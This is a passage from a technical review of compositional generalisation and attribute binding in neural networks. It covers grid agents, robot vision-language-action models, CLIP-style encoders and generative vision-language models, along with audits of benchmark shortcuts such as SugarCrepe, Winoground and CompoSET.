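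Two of the failures came at least partly from the suite. ReaSCAN includes large boxes that can contain other objects. If an object sat in the same cell as a box's corner, the program added together the lists of numbers describing them. The sum for a small circle and a big box is the same as for a big circle and a small box, so no network could tell which size belonged to which object. Representing a scene as a sum always loses this binding. Giving boxes their own entries in the list raised GroCoT's score on "same size as" with "inside of" from 73 to 86 per cent.

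The other case is a clause nested inside another, as in "the green circle that is in the same column as the red square that is in the same row as a blue cylinder". The last clause is meant to describe the square. In training, however, the last clause of a two-clause command always began with "and" and described the first object, which here is the circle. A network that treats the second "that is" like "and" is consistent with every training example, and GroCoT's answers fitted this reading 93 per cent of the time. Because the training data fit both readings, a wrong answer here is poor evidence that the network cannot generalise. When Sikarwar and colleagues added some of these nested commands to the training data and tested on commands with one more level of nesting, the network scored 86 per cent.

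### Richer environments

All of these agents see the whole grid from above, and the view stays fixed while they move. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues had already found in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019) that the viewpoint can affect generalisation. They trained agents by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards an agent for doing the right thing instead of giving it a sequence to imitate.

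In one experiment, the agents learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed. The test was to put the other seven on the bed. Hill and colleagues set the same task in a grid and in a simulated three-dimensional room, with five agents in each condition:

| Environment | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view from above | 99% | 40% |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
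| Three-dimensional room | 99% | 63% |

Most of the difference between the grid and the room disappeared once the agent's view of the grid moved with it. This is probably because an object two cells ahead then looks the same wherever the agent is, so the agent can reuse what it has learned. Limiting how much of the grid the agent could see did not have the same effect by itself. The benefit seems to come more from the moving view, which realistic environments happen to have, than from realism itself.

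In another experiment, an agent had to move to a named object, such as "a red ball", while a nearly identical network had to identify from a single still image whether the object was on the left or the right. On new pairs of colour and shape, the agent succeeded every time and the still-image network 80 per cent of the time. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the many views an agent gets as it moves. But the still-image network also did slightly worse in training, perhaps because it could not get closer to the objects, so part of the gap may reflect poorer vision.

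Negation was still difficult for agents in a richer world. In the same kind of room, they learned commands such as "find something that is not a box", with two objects to choose from. After training on six negated words, they were right about new words only 40 per cent of the time, so they more often went to the object they should have avoided. Accuracy rose to 60 per cent with 40 training words and 78 per cent with 100, so variety in training helped, as it did with SQOOP.

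In Hill and colleagues' most impressive result, agents that had trained on a larger set could put new objects in the right place over 90 per cent of the time. But lifting worked in almost the same way for every object in their room, whereas a physical robot has to grip a mug differently from a marker pen. A verb and a noun are easier to combine if the action hardly depends on the object, which may also be why even gSCAN's baseline could push heavy squares.

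### Robot models with broad earlier training

The agents described so far were trained from scratch. Many current robots instead use *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Researchers train such a model on a large, varied dataset and then adapt it to particular tasks.

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, tested two of these models with a simulated robot arm. An apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker lie on a table, and the instruction is to grasp one of them. For the held-out test, they divided the table into five small regions. Each object appeared in three of them during training and in the other two only in the test. They adapted SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters, and ran 100 trials in each condition:

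| Outcome | Seen pairings | Held-out pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped the named object | 44% | 0% |
| Ended within 5 cm of the named object | 100% | 2% |
| Grasped any object at some point | 57% | 31% |

In the second row, the arm always reached the named object on seen pairings, so the model could connect the word to the right place among several. On new pairings it reached the object in only 2 per cent of trials, whereas choosing one of the five regions at random would have succeeded in about 20 per cent. This suggests that the model had learned where each object could not be, just as a captioning network can learn to reject words that are false throughout training.

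The arm moved smoothly and without hesitation even when it went to the wrong place, which an overall success score would not have shown. Agents that pursue the wrong goal can be similarly competent but misdirected.

Emukpere and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from trials in which the objects could be anywhere on the table. SmolVLA succeeded in 2 per cent of these trials after 10,000 demonstrations and in 1 per cent after 100,000. With only one object on the table, it succeeded in 15 per cent. They take the improvement to mean that choosing the object is the main difficulty. But SmolVLA still failed in 85 per cent of trials when it had no choice to make, so controlling the arm must also have been a serious difficulty. The held-out pairings are better evidence, because the arm had no trouble reaching objects in familiar places in those trials.

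The larger model, π0.5, has 3.6 billion parameters and succeeded in only 6 per cent of trials with random placement. Emukpere and colleagues did not test it on held-out pairings, so the drop to zero was found in only one small model. That drop still shows that broad earlier training is not always enough. SmolVLA averages 87 per cent on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot tasks. Each object in LIBERO stays within a few centimetres of its usual place, so a model can succeed partly by remembering where things are.

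Other combinations seem easier. In *APT* (2026), a robot learned to put items from a table into a box and close it, and separately to pick up objects and place them elsewhere. Both π0.5 and a new model, APT, succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on each task. APT could also do both tasks when a single instruction joined them. This test combines whole tasks the robot has already learned, so the model has to switch from one to the other but doesn't have to change how it does either.

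*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) adapts LIBERO so that each test changes one thing about a familiar task: the destination, the object to move or the surrounding scene. Another set of tests uses objects that the robot never handled in training. Each test has 50 starting positions, and ten unchanged tasks provide a comparison, so experimenters can find out which kind of change a model can't handle.

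## Tests of pretrained vision-language models on artificial scenes

Outsiders cannot know which combinations are missing from the training data of a web-trained vision-language model. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested leading commercial models and acknowledged that they did not know the training data in detail. Publishing the data would only partly solve the problem, because searching the captions for "red cube" would miss any red cube left out of its image's caption.

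A correct answer about a red cube may therefore reflect training on thousands of red cubes.

Researchers have two ways around this. They can test only binding, which doesn't require new combinations. Or they can *fine-tune* the model, which means continuing its training on a small dataset, and then test it on other combinations. "Held out" then means only that a combination was missing from the fine-tuning data, so pretraining may still contribute to a good score. A bad score is more informative, especially if the model did better before fine-tuning, because it must then have learned something from the fine-tuning combinations that gives wrong answers on the held-out ones.

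### The Concept Binding Benchmark

In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) tested the dual encoder CLIP both frozen (without further training) and fine-tuned. Their Concept Binding Benchmark uses CLEVR-style images with three shapes and eight colours. For each image the model picks one of five labels, so guessing would score 20 per cent.

The split is almost the same as CoGenT's. The eight test pairs are the cubes and cylinders of Condition B, such as the red cube and the blue cylinder. Of the 16 pairs in Condition A, 14 are for fine-tuning and two, the brown cube and the green cylinder, are for validation. In the fine-tuning images, a red object that isn't a sphere is always a cylinder, so a model can again use colour as a shortcut for identifying shape.

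Some images show a single object, and others show two objects that differ in both shape and colour, with each label describing only one of them. If an image contains a red cube and a yellow sphere, and the true label is "red cube", two of the four false labels are the swaps "red sphere" and "yellow cube". The other two are random, such as "blue sphere".

For these images, one third is a more useful baseline than 20 per cent. A model that recognises every colour and shape but doesn't bind each colour to its shape can reject the random labels, since each mentions something absent. It must then guess among the true label and the two swaps, which gives it a one-in-three chance of being right. Researchers say such a model treats the scene as a *bag of words*, an unordered collection of its parts.

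Lewis and colleagues also replaced CLIP's text encoder with simple formulas for combining word vectors. An additive formula sums the vectors for the colour and the shape. A matrix formula gives each colour its own matrix, which transforms the vector for the shape. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | One object, fine-tuning pairs | One object, new pairs | Two objects, fine-tuning pairs | Two objects, new pairs |
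|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, frozen | 94 | 92 | 27 | 31 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 99 | 79 | 87 | 0.25 |
| Additive formula | 100 | 85 | 32 | 21 |
| Matrix formula | 100 | 1 | 99 | 0.1 |

Frozen CLIP named single objects well but scored close to one third when there were two. In about 98 per cent of its errors on new pairs in two-object images, it got only the colour or only the shape wrong, as it would if it chose a swapped label. As the theory predicts, the additive formula extended to new pairs but could not bind colours to shapes. The more flexible matrix formula fitted the fine-tuning pairs almost perfectly but failed on new ones, even with a single object.

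Fine-tuning made CLIP worse at labelling new single objects, apparently because it learned the same shortcut from colour to shape as the module network that Mascharka and colleagues trained on CoGenT. In 93 per cent of its errors, the fine-tuned model chose the right colour but the wrong shape, whereas frozen CLIP had mostly chosen the wrong colour. If the false labels were a random sample of the other 23, only about a third of images had a false label with the right colour. The fine-tuned model chose such a label for about 20 per cent of all images, or roughly 60 per cent of those where one was available.

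A model that had learned nothing would score 20 per cent with two objects, so the score of 0.25 per cent needs another explanation, probably the false labels used in fine-tuning.

The benchmark also tests spatial relations, but its test set contains only one arrangement, a cylinder in front of a cube. Frozen CLIP scored zero on it. Its errors split evenly between captions with the wrong relation and captions with the objects in the wrong order, as would happen if one particular wrong caption scored highest for every image. The score is therefore weak evidence about how CLIP handles spatial relations in general.

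### One model with two sets of answers

In their 2025 extension of the benchmark, Pearson and colleagues added cones, which brings the number of pairs to 32, and a separate in-distribution test. They compared three kinds of model:

- CLIP embeds the image and the label separately.
- ViLT is a Transformer that processes patches of the image and words of the label together.
- Diffusion Classifier is built from the image generator Stable Diffusion. It adds random noise to the image, has the generator predict that noise with the help of each label in turn, and picks the label that gives the smallest error.

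Pearson and colleagues fine-tuned these models with true labels only. They then used two sets of answers for two-object images. The easier set contains the true label and two other labels from the unseen pairs, for example "yellow cube", "grey cylinder" and "brown sphere" for an image with a yellow cube. The harder set contains five labels, some of which can be familiar, and two of its false labels are swaps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

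| Model | Unseen pairs, three labels | Unseen pairs, five labels | Familiar pairs, five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33 | 20 | 20 |
| CLIP, frozen | 70 | 34 | 22 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 80 | 23 | 75 |
| ViLT, frozen | 67 | 29 | 33 |
| ViLT, fine-tuned | 99 | 83 | 100 |
| Diffusion Classifier, frozen | 58 | 39 | 35 |
| Diffusion Classifier, fine-tuned | 73 | 73 | 52 |

Fine-tuning appeared to help CLIP with unseen pairs when there were three labels but to harm it when there were five. With three labels, fine-tuned CLIP scored 80.15 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for frozen CLIP. With five, the fine-tuned model scored 23.38 per cent, which was lower than frozen CLIP's score.

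The higher score is not evidence of binding. In the example above, a model can reject "grey cylinder" and "brown sphere" if nothing in the image is grey or brown. A model without binding could then guess among the other three labels and score about a third. Fine-tuned CLIP scored lower than that, so it must have tended to choose the swaps.

The drop of 57 points has no single clear cause, because moving from three labels to five adds options, familiar labels and swaps all at once. The familiar pairs provide a partial control, since fine-tuned CLIP's accuracy on them fell by only 15 points, from 90 to 75 per cent, even though that test also added swaps. This suggests that CLIP scores labels from fine-tuning too highly, which raises its accuracy when the true label is familiar but lowers it otherwise. Its 75 per cent on familiar pairs may therefore overstate how well it binds. A test with five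 unseen labels, two of them swaps, would separate the effects of familiarity and binding.

ViLT's 83 per cent is much better evidence, because it is far above one third and comes from the harder set of answers. ViLT compares individual words with individual image patches, which a dual encoder can't do, so its success fits Kang and colleagues' argument that compressing a scene into one vector makes binding difficult.

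Even so, ViLT scored only 77 per cent on unseen pairs when the image held a single object, compared with 91 for fine-tuned CLIP and 99 for Diffusion Classifier. It confused cyan cones with blue ones, for example. Models chose from all 32 labels in this single-object test, which probably explains why ViLT scored lower with one object than with two. Scores from the two tests are not comparable, even though both are percentages of correct labels on similar images.

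Diffusion Classifier's results are hard to interpret because, after fine-tuning, it was correct on 73 per cent of unseen pairs but only 52 per cent of familiar ones. A model that could bind reliably should do at least as well on familiar pairs. Pearson and colleagues conclude that it lacks a consistent ability to bind attributes to objects.

### Left and right

Pearson and colleagues tested spatial relations in the same two ways. In the five-caption version, two of the false captions name the right shapes but reverse their positions, so a model that ignores position would again score about a third.

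On unseen arrangements with three captions, fine-tuned CLIP scored 94 per cent and Diffusion Classifier 87. With five captions, CLIP scored 34.75 per cent and Diffusion Classifier 38.25, so neither clearly did better than a model that ignores position. CLIP's five-caption score is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 16 points, so some runs may have learned something about left and right while others did worse than guessing.

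In the published table of five-caption results, three of the four scores for fine-tuned ViLT are identical to those for frozen ViLT, including the standard deviations, but appear one column further left. This looks like a copying error, so those figures can't support a conclusion about ViLT.

Pearson and colleagues also write that, with three answer options, all the models did substantially worse on relations than on two-object labels. Their figures for the unseen test combinations contradict this. Fine-tuned CLIP scored 80 per cent on two-object labels and 94 per cent on relations, and Diffusion Classifier scored 73 and 87, while fine-tuned ViLT fell from 99 to 65. Whether relations are harder to recombine than colours and shapes therefore depends heavily on the model and the answer options.

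The evidence that these models confuse left and right is stronger. Pearson and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings of captions mostly cluster by the shapes mentioned, regardless of how the shapes are arranged, and that fine-tuning separated only one of the clusters. They also asked the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw a cylinder and a cone twice, once with the cylinder on the left and once with it on the right. It put the cylinder on the left both times, as in the fine-tuning images.

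*Quantum Models with Multi-Stage Training for Compositional Concept Generalization* reuses the relational images in a simpler test, where the model chooses between the true caption and one with "left" and "right" swapped. CLIP fine-tuned for this task scored 76 per cent in training and 50 per cent on the test arrangements, which is no better than guessing.

The best quantum-inspired model that started from CLIP's embeddings scored 72 per cent, but the program built its image codes from an average code for each shape rather than from the test images. This removes most of the difficulty of perceiving a scene with two objects. The same kind of model scored 55 per cent when given CLIP's embedding of the actual image.

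### When a label is always false

The fine-tuned CLIP of Pearson and colleagues scored 23 per cent on unseen pairs in two-object images with five labels, against 0.25 per cent for the fine-tuned CLIP in the 2022 benchmark by Lewis and colleagues. Pearson and colleagues suggest that false labels explain the difference. Lewis and colleagues had fine-tuned CLIP with both true and false labels, and the false ones included the held-out pairs, so the model could learn to reject those labels.

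The 2022 split makes this hazard unusually severe. In the fine-tuning images, cubes and cylinders have no colours in common. Swapping the colours of a cube and a cylinder therefore always produces two held-out pairs, as in this example:

| | Fine-tuning image | Test image |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | blue cube, red cylinder | red cube, blue cylinder |
| True label | "blue cube" | "red cube" |
| Swapped labels | "red cube", "blue cylinder" | "blue cube", "red cylinder" |

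A model could label the fine-tuning images correctly without binding colours to shapes, by recognising the colours and shapes in an image and picking whichever matching label was correct during fine-tuning. This rule gives wrong answers on the test images, so a model that relied on it would score close to zero on the new pairs, as fine-tuned CLIP did.

False labels are a convincing explanation for the score, but nobody seems to have tested this by fine-tuning the same model with and without them. The 2022 and 2025 experiments also differ in their shapes, amount of data and training method. False labels cannot be the only problem, because CLIP still scored below a third after fine-tuning on true labels alone.

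Lewis and colleagues provide some more direct evidence from a version of CLIP in which they fine-tuned only the word vectors. Lowering the scores of all familiar labels by a fixed amount raised its accuracy on new single objects from 89 to 96 per cent. The model could evidently recognise most of the new pairs but had been scoring familiar labels too high. The same correction did not help on images with two objects. This may be because the model could not bind properties to objects, or because the size of the correction was set using validation images whose swaps were themselves unfamiliar.

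The left-right experiment in *Quantum Models with Multi-Stage Training for Compositional Concept Generalization* could have the same problem. If "cone right cube" is a training caption, the false caption paired with it is "cone left cube", which may be one of the held-out captions. The fine-tuned CLIP scored 11 per cent on the validation arrangements, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It could score this low if it had learned to reject captions that were always false during training.

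Other evidence suggests that training with false options does not necessarily teach a model to reject the words in them. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned three generative models on multiple-choice questions about photographs, each with two plausible wrong answers. One of them, LLaVA-NeXT, improved from 63 to 86 per cent on an independent set of spatial questions. About two-thirds of the gain also appeared with relation words that had only been wrong options in training. If the model had simply learned to reject those words, its accuracy on them should have fallen.

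The two situations differ because LLaVA-NeXT has to learn about single words, which it knows well from pretraining, and because photographs offer no shortcut as tidy as the one in the table above. The hazard probably depends on how reliably a false label can be recognised as false.

### Generative models and the binding problem

Most current vision-language models generate text instead of scoring labels, so an experimenter can ask them about a scene directly. In 2024, Campbell and colleagues did this with GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers used *visual search*, a task from psychology in which someone looks for a target among other objects, called distractors.

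In the easy version, the target has a colour that nothing else has, such as a green circle among red ones. In the hard version, the target is a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so the model has to bind colour and shape to identify it. The program generated images with 4 to 50 distractors, and half of the images contained a target.

All four models answered every question correctly on the easy version, regardless of the number of distractors. On the hard version they were right about 90 per cent of the time with five objects and much less often with more. The number of objects therefore can't fully explain the errors on the hard version. The easy version was an important control because crowding alone can cause errors in weaker models. When Chodavarapu asked the older LLaVA-1.5 whether a colour was present in a drawing, which requires no binding, its error rate rose from 6 per cent with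 one shape to 42 per cent with five.

Campbell and colleagues also had the models list every object in a scene. They counted *feature triplets*, sets of three objects where one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. The models made more errors on scenes with more triplets, which is good evidence that they were confusing objects that shared features.

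They take binding errors as a sign that a model reuses one internal code for "red" across objects, which is what compositional generalisation needs. A model with a separate code for every combination, such as one for red squares and another for green squares, would have nothing to mix up, but what it learned about red squares would not help with red triangles. On this view, the models failed to tell arrangements apart because they had the kind of representation that helps with new combinations.

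The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the models handle new combinations well. An imprecise code for each combination could also make similar objects easy to confuse.

Later work has looked for the cause inside open models. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that generative vision-language models tell objects apart using a position-based index that works the same way whatever the objects' colour or shape. They traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) attributes Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors in visual search to interference between objects that share features.

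Campbell and colleagues worried that training a model on scenes with many objects might fix its binding errors only by giving it a separate code for each combination of features, which would make it generalise less well. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) report a more encouraging result in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*. The Transformers they trained from scratch on controlled data could bind new combinations if they had seen enough others in training. These models combined colour and shape in a way that resembles multiplication.

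A made-up example with single numbers illustrates why this helps. Let red be 1, blue 2, square 3 and circle 5. Adding everything gives 11 for a red square and a blue circle, and also 11 for a blue square and a red circle. Multiplying within each object and then adding gives different results:

- red square and blue circle: (1 × 3) + (2 × 5) = 13
- blue square and red circle: (2 × 3) + (1 × 5) = 11

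The code for "red" is still the same in every object, so it can combine with a shape it has never occurred with. According to Uselis and colleagues, CLIP's embedding of a scene is also a sum of codes for its objects, which is why the binding of properties to objects can be recovered from the image embedding alone. But the complicated way CLIP forms those object codes probably prevents its image and text encoders from learning a shared method that works for new combinations.

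### Frontier models in 2026

The search results from 2024 are out of date. The decline was still visible in 2025, when *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) reported that GPT-4o became less accurate on searches that required binding as the number of distractors grew. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, a preprint from June 2026, tested newer models as well. The program drew a red T among red Ls and black Ts, and the model had to answer in one word whether there was a red T. With 32 letters in the image, accuracy was as follows:

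| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no extended reasoning | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Each figure comes from 50 images, so 98 per cent means one mistake and is compatible with a true accuracy of about 90 per cent. The gap between GPT-4o and the newest models in the table is far too large to be chance. When every letter was black and the only clue was how each letter's strokes fitted together, Claude Opus 4.8 made no mistakes, and GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent with 32 letters.

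These results weaken the idea that generative models need to go through objects one by one in writing. GPT-5.5 produced more intermediate reasoning for images with more objects, but Claude Opus 4.8 was just as accurate and typically used about five tokens (fragments of text) per image. Claude may still process objects in sequence internally, which token counts wouldn't show.

The weaker models' failures may not be failures of binding. A model that confuses the features of a red L and a black T should report a red T that isn't there, but Wick found almost no such errors. GPT-4o scored 50 per cent because it answered "no" to nearly everything. It may have been unable to tell small Ts from small Ls. Wick checked for this by blurring the images, but only with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

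There appear to be no published tests of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 as of early October 2026. The scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are good evidence that frontier models can now bind colour to shape in crowded artificial scenes, but they do not measure compositional generalisation, because a model trained on the web has almost certainly seen red Ts before.

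## Audits: shortcuts, text-only baselines and scoring rules

A high benchmark score is evidence of an ability only if a model needs that ability to score well. Researchers can audit a benchmark for this by running models that receive only part of the input, such as the caption without the image, or by working out which kinds of model the scoring rule favours. These audits have found flaws in synthetic benchmarks as well as in those built from photographs.

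### A leak in ShapeWorld's captions

Kuhnle and Copestake trained ten networks, one of which was a text-only baseline. On the dataset with several shapes per image, it judged about 67 per cent of the test captions correctly without receiving any images. Three networks that received images scored between 68 and 72 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the captions alone could account for most of their apparent understanding of the images.

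This table breaks down the test scores, in per cent, by type of caption:

| Test captions | Text-only | Multiplication | Parallel co-attention | Alternating co-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50 | 54 | 65 | 53 |
| False, random attributes | 68 | 79 | 68 | 78 |
| False, attributes from the scene | 100 | 95 | 79 | 95 |
| All | 67 | 72 | 69 | 68 |

The text-only network rejected every false caption built from attributes in the scene. These should be the hardest to reject, because rejecting them requires binding attributes to objects, but they probably have a recognisable form. Suppose a scene contains a red square and a blue circle. "There is a red shape" and "There is a circle" are both true, so the program can make a false caption from these attributes only by combining a colour with a shape, as in "There is a red circle". Many true captions name only one of the two, so a network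 could do fairly well by rejecting any caption that names both.

The figures fit this explanation. If half of the captions are true and the false ones are split equally between the two types, the text-only network's scores of 50, 68 and 100 give a weighted average of 67.

The order in which a program samples scenes and captions can cause a similar leak. Suppose a program writes equal numbers of general captions like "There is a blue shape" and specific ones like "There is a blue circle", then checks each one against a random scene with six shapes. About 60 per cent of the general captions are true, but only about 10 per cent of the specific ones. If the program then takes equal numbers of true and false captions, a model that accepts every general caption and rejects every specific one will be correct about 77 per cent of the time. Kuhnle and Copestake acknowledge that they could not always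 sample captions uniformly, because a specific caption may not apply to a scene and the program must then try again.

They nevertheless describe their data as free of "uncontrolled noise, biases or hidden correlations", which their own text-only result contradicts. They also write that the networks that failed to combine image and text tended to give the same answer every time. This is roughly true of the text-only network on the dataset with one shape per image, where it accepted nearly everything and scored 50 per cent, but not on the dataset with several shapes.

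The leak also affects what we can conclude from the held-out test. On training data, the multiplication network judged 76 per cent of true captions correctly, compared with 48 per cent for the text-only network, so it was clearly using the images. On the test data, it scored within five points of the text-only network on true captions and on false captions built from attributes in the scene. Its only clear lead, of 11 points, was on false captions with random attributes. It may have relied more on the form of the caption when the combinations were unfamiliar.

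A designer can fix this leak by making half the captions of each form true and half false. If the fix has worked, the text-only baseline should score about 50 per cent.

Pearson and colleagues also say that their simple synthetic images rule out spurious correlations. Such images remove misleading backgrounds, but they can't stop captions from leaking the answer or a model from favouring familiar labels, as fine-tuned CLIP seems to have done in their five-label test.

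### Implausible captions about photographs

Many benchmarks for pretrained models use photographs, typically pairing a human-written caption with a false one that a program made by replacing, swapping or shuffling words. The false captions include "The grass is eating the horse" and "Empty zebras", which a model can reject without seeing the photograph.

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well this shortcut works. It tested two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar, and took the caption each model scored higher as its answer. On nine of ten existing benchmark tasks, a text-only model did better than the best of 17 versions of CLIP.

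They then built a new benchmark, SugarCrepe, in three stages. First, ChatGPT wrote false captions that were meant to be fluent and sensible. For example, it changed "Two adult bears play fight in the water" to "A flock of ducks play fight in the water". The older method's false caption had the bears fighting in soda. Next, people removed captions that happened to be true, such as one that changed "child" to "girl" when the child in the photograph was a girl.

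In the last stage, Hsieh and colleagues balanced the pairs. Suppose the true caption is more plausible than the false one by a certain amount in 300 pairs, and the false caption is more plausible by the same amount in another 100. They would keep all of the second group and a random 100 from the first. They did this for plausibility and grammar together, which left 7,512 pairs.

The two text-only models score about 50 per cent on SugarCrepe. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the balancing step was designed to produce that score for those two models.

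SugarCrepe found a smaller advantage for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to tell true captions from altered ones, than earlier tests had. On false captions made by the older method of swapping words, this training gave 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, the best NegCLIP model scored 76 per cent and the ordinary one 71, while people scored 99.5. When the older method made captions false by adding "no" or "not", NegCLIP could reach 99.5 per cent, presumably because it had learned to reject captions containing those words.

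Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP had learned to exploit flaws in the older captions instead of learning compositional understanding. This is probably right for negation. For the other types, ChatGPT wrote SugarCrepe's false captions, so their style also differs from that of NegCLIP's training captions. Some of the lost advantage could therefore come from the unfamiliar style rather than the removal of shortcuts.

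### What the repair left behind

Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* and found that SugarCrepe still had a large text-only shortcut. They trained captioning models, gave them only the two captions, and counted the one assigned the higher probability as the model's answer. These models averaged between 79 and 82 per cent, while CLIP, which also had the photograph, averaged 73 per cent.

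The table compares CLIP with two text-only methods. One sums the log probabilities that the language model LLaMA assigns to each caption's tokens and picks the caption with the higher total. The other uses a captioning model trained only on text.

| Type of false caption | CLIP | LLaMA, total probability | Text-only captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | 68% | 94% | 99% |
| Added object | 77% | 92% | 98% |
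| Replaced object | 91% | 46% | 58% |
| Replaced attribute | 80% | 59% | 71% |
| Replaced relation | 69% | 67% | 74% |
| Swapped attributes | 64% | 70% | 77% |
| Swapped objects | 61% | 69% | 75% |

Captions with something added are easy to reject because each extra token lowers the total log probability, so LLaMA usually gives the longer caption a lower score. Dividing the total by the number of tokens doesn't remove this shortcut. LLaMA was then right about only 16 per cent of the captions with an added object, so reversing every answer would have scored 84 per cent.

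The leak varies by category. On replaced objects, CLIP did far better than either text-only method, so this part of SugarCrepe does require the image. On the two kinds of swap, which are the most relevant to binding, both text-only methods beat CLIP, so a score of 75 per cent on the swaps won't by itself be evidence that a future model can bind. The result doesn't mean that CLIP was using the same shortcut, since its scores would then be higher.

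The balancing step failed because it protected the benchmark only from the models used for balancing. Udandarao and colleagues found that the grammar model Hsieh and colleagues had used scored 53 per cent, but two related models scored 68 per cent and another language model, Flan-T5-XL, scored almost 80 per cent.

*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) had already found signs of this. The vision-language model BLIP can estimate how probable a caption is without an image, and this estimate alone picked the right caption in 75 per cent of SugarCrepe pairs. In the same tests, though, a version of Flan-T5 scored 50 per cent, compared with the 80 per cent that Udandarao and colleagues reported. The two groups may have used different versions of the model or turned its output into a choice differently. Whatever the reason, a text-only score near 50 per cent is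 evidence only that one method found no leak.

A fairer way to report results is to compare a model's scores with and without the image. BLIP scored 92 per cent on SugarCrepe when it estimated the caption's probability given the image, about 17 percentage points more than it scored without the image. That gain is better evidence of visual understanding than the 92 per cent alone.

Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source, since a model can otherwise learn to recognise the source. The same applies to images. If the true image is a photograph and the false one comes from an image generator, a model can tell them apart without reading the caption.

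### Scoring two images and two captions together

A designer can prevent text-only success by making each caption true of one image and false of another, much as Goyal and colleagues did by finding a second photograph for each question. *Winoground* (2022) applied this idea to captions. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions, and the captions use the same words in different arrangements. A model gives a similarity score to each of the four pairings:

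| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | a (correct) | b (wrong) |
| Caption 2 | c (wrong) | d (correct) |

The model passes the caption test if it picks the right caption for each image, which requires a > c and d > b. It passes the image test if it picks the right image for each caption, which requires a > b and d > c. *Winoground* calls the results the text score and the image score, respectively, but *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) uses these names the other way round, so comparisons between papers need care.

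The *group score* is the percentage of items on which a model passes both tests. To pass both, it must give each of the two correct pairings a higher similarity than either of the wrong ones. A text-only model can't do this because it gives a caption the same score with both images. A model that ignores the captions also fails, since it gives an image the same score with both captions.

If the four similarities were random numbers, a model would pass both tests one time in six (16.7 per cent). Four numbers can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 equally likely orders. The two correct pairings rank above the two wrong ones in four of these orders, because the correct pairings can be in either order and so can the wrong ones.

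A random model has a one-in-four chance of passing each test. Both tests use the same four numbers, so a random model that passes one has a two-in-three chance of passing the other. Its chance of passing both is therefore one in six, rather than the one in 16 it would be if the tests were independent.

### CompoSET: one edit at a time

Winoground controls the captions more tightly than the images, which can show quite different scenes. Delisle and Perona (2026) tried to control both in *CompoSET*. They made about 22 edited versions of each of 80 detailed scenes, giving 1,776 pairs. In one pair, the only intended difference between the images is that a metal tin changes from red to blue, and the captions differ in the colour word. An edit changes 8 per cent of the pixels on average, while about 97 per cent differ between the paired images in Winoground and several other benchmarks.

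There are 16 kinds of edit. Some change one thing, such as an object's colour, material or position, or the number of objects. Others swap a property between two objects, so that a red tin and a blue bottle become a blue tin and a red bottle. Each pair has short, medium and long captions, which describe the same edit with different amounts of context.

This design does not guarantee ground truth by construction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scene descriptions and captions, and an image generator from Google drew the scenes and the edits. The generator can get edits wrong, so one of the two researchers reviewed every pair and discarded 511 of 2,287 attempts, or 22.4 per cent. The discard rate was 41 per cent for edits meant to remove an object.

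As a further check, they had another Google model look for unintended changes in 300 of the remaining pairs, then examined each change it reported and confirmed unintended changes in only two pairs. The result is reassuring, but the check can't detect changes that both the reviewer and the model missed, and no second person repeated the main review.

Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders, and all of them had a group score below 16.7 per cent. The best was SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same type as CLIP, at 13.9 per cent. The table gives group scores for four of the models:

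| Model | All edits | One colour changed | Two colours swapped | Object removed | Transparency changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.4% | 20.4% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| NegCLIP | 7.0% | 30.6% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| SigLIP-2 | 13.9% | 36.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DreamLIP | 13.7% | 52.4% | 18.6% | 0.6% | 1.7% |

All 22 models scored between 17 and 52 per cent on changed colours. On swapped colours, 21 scored below 6 per cent; the exception was DreamLIP, which was trained on long, detailed captions. A model can match a changed colour by detecting whether the image contains red or blue, but both colours are present before and after a swap. The contrast is therefore good evidence that those 21 encoders detect colours much better than they bind them to objects.

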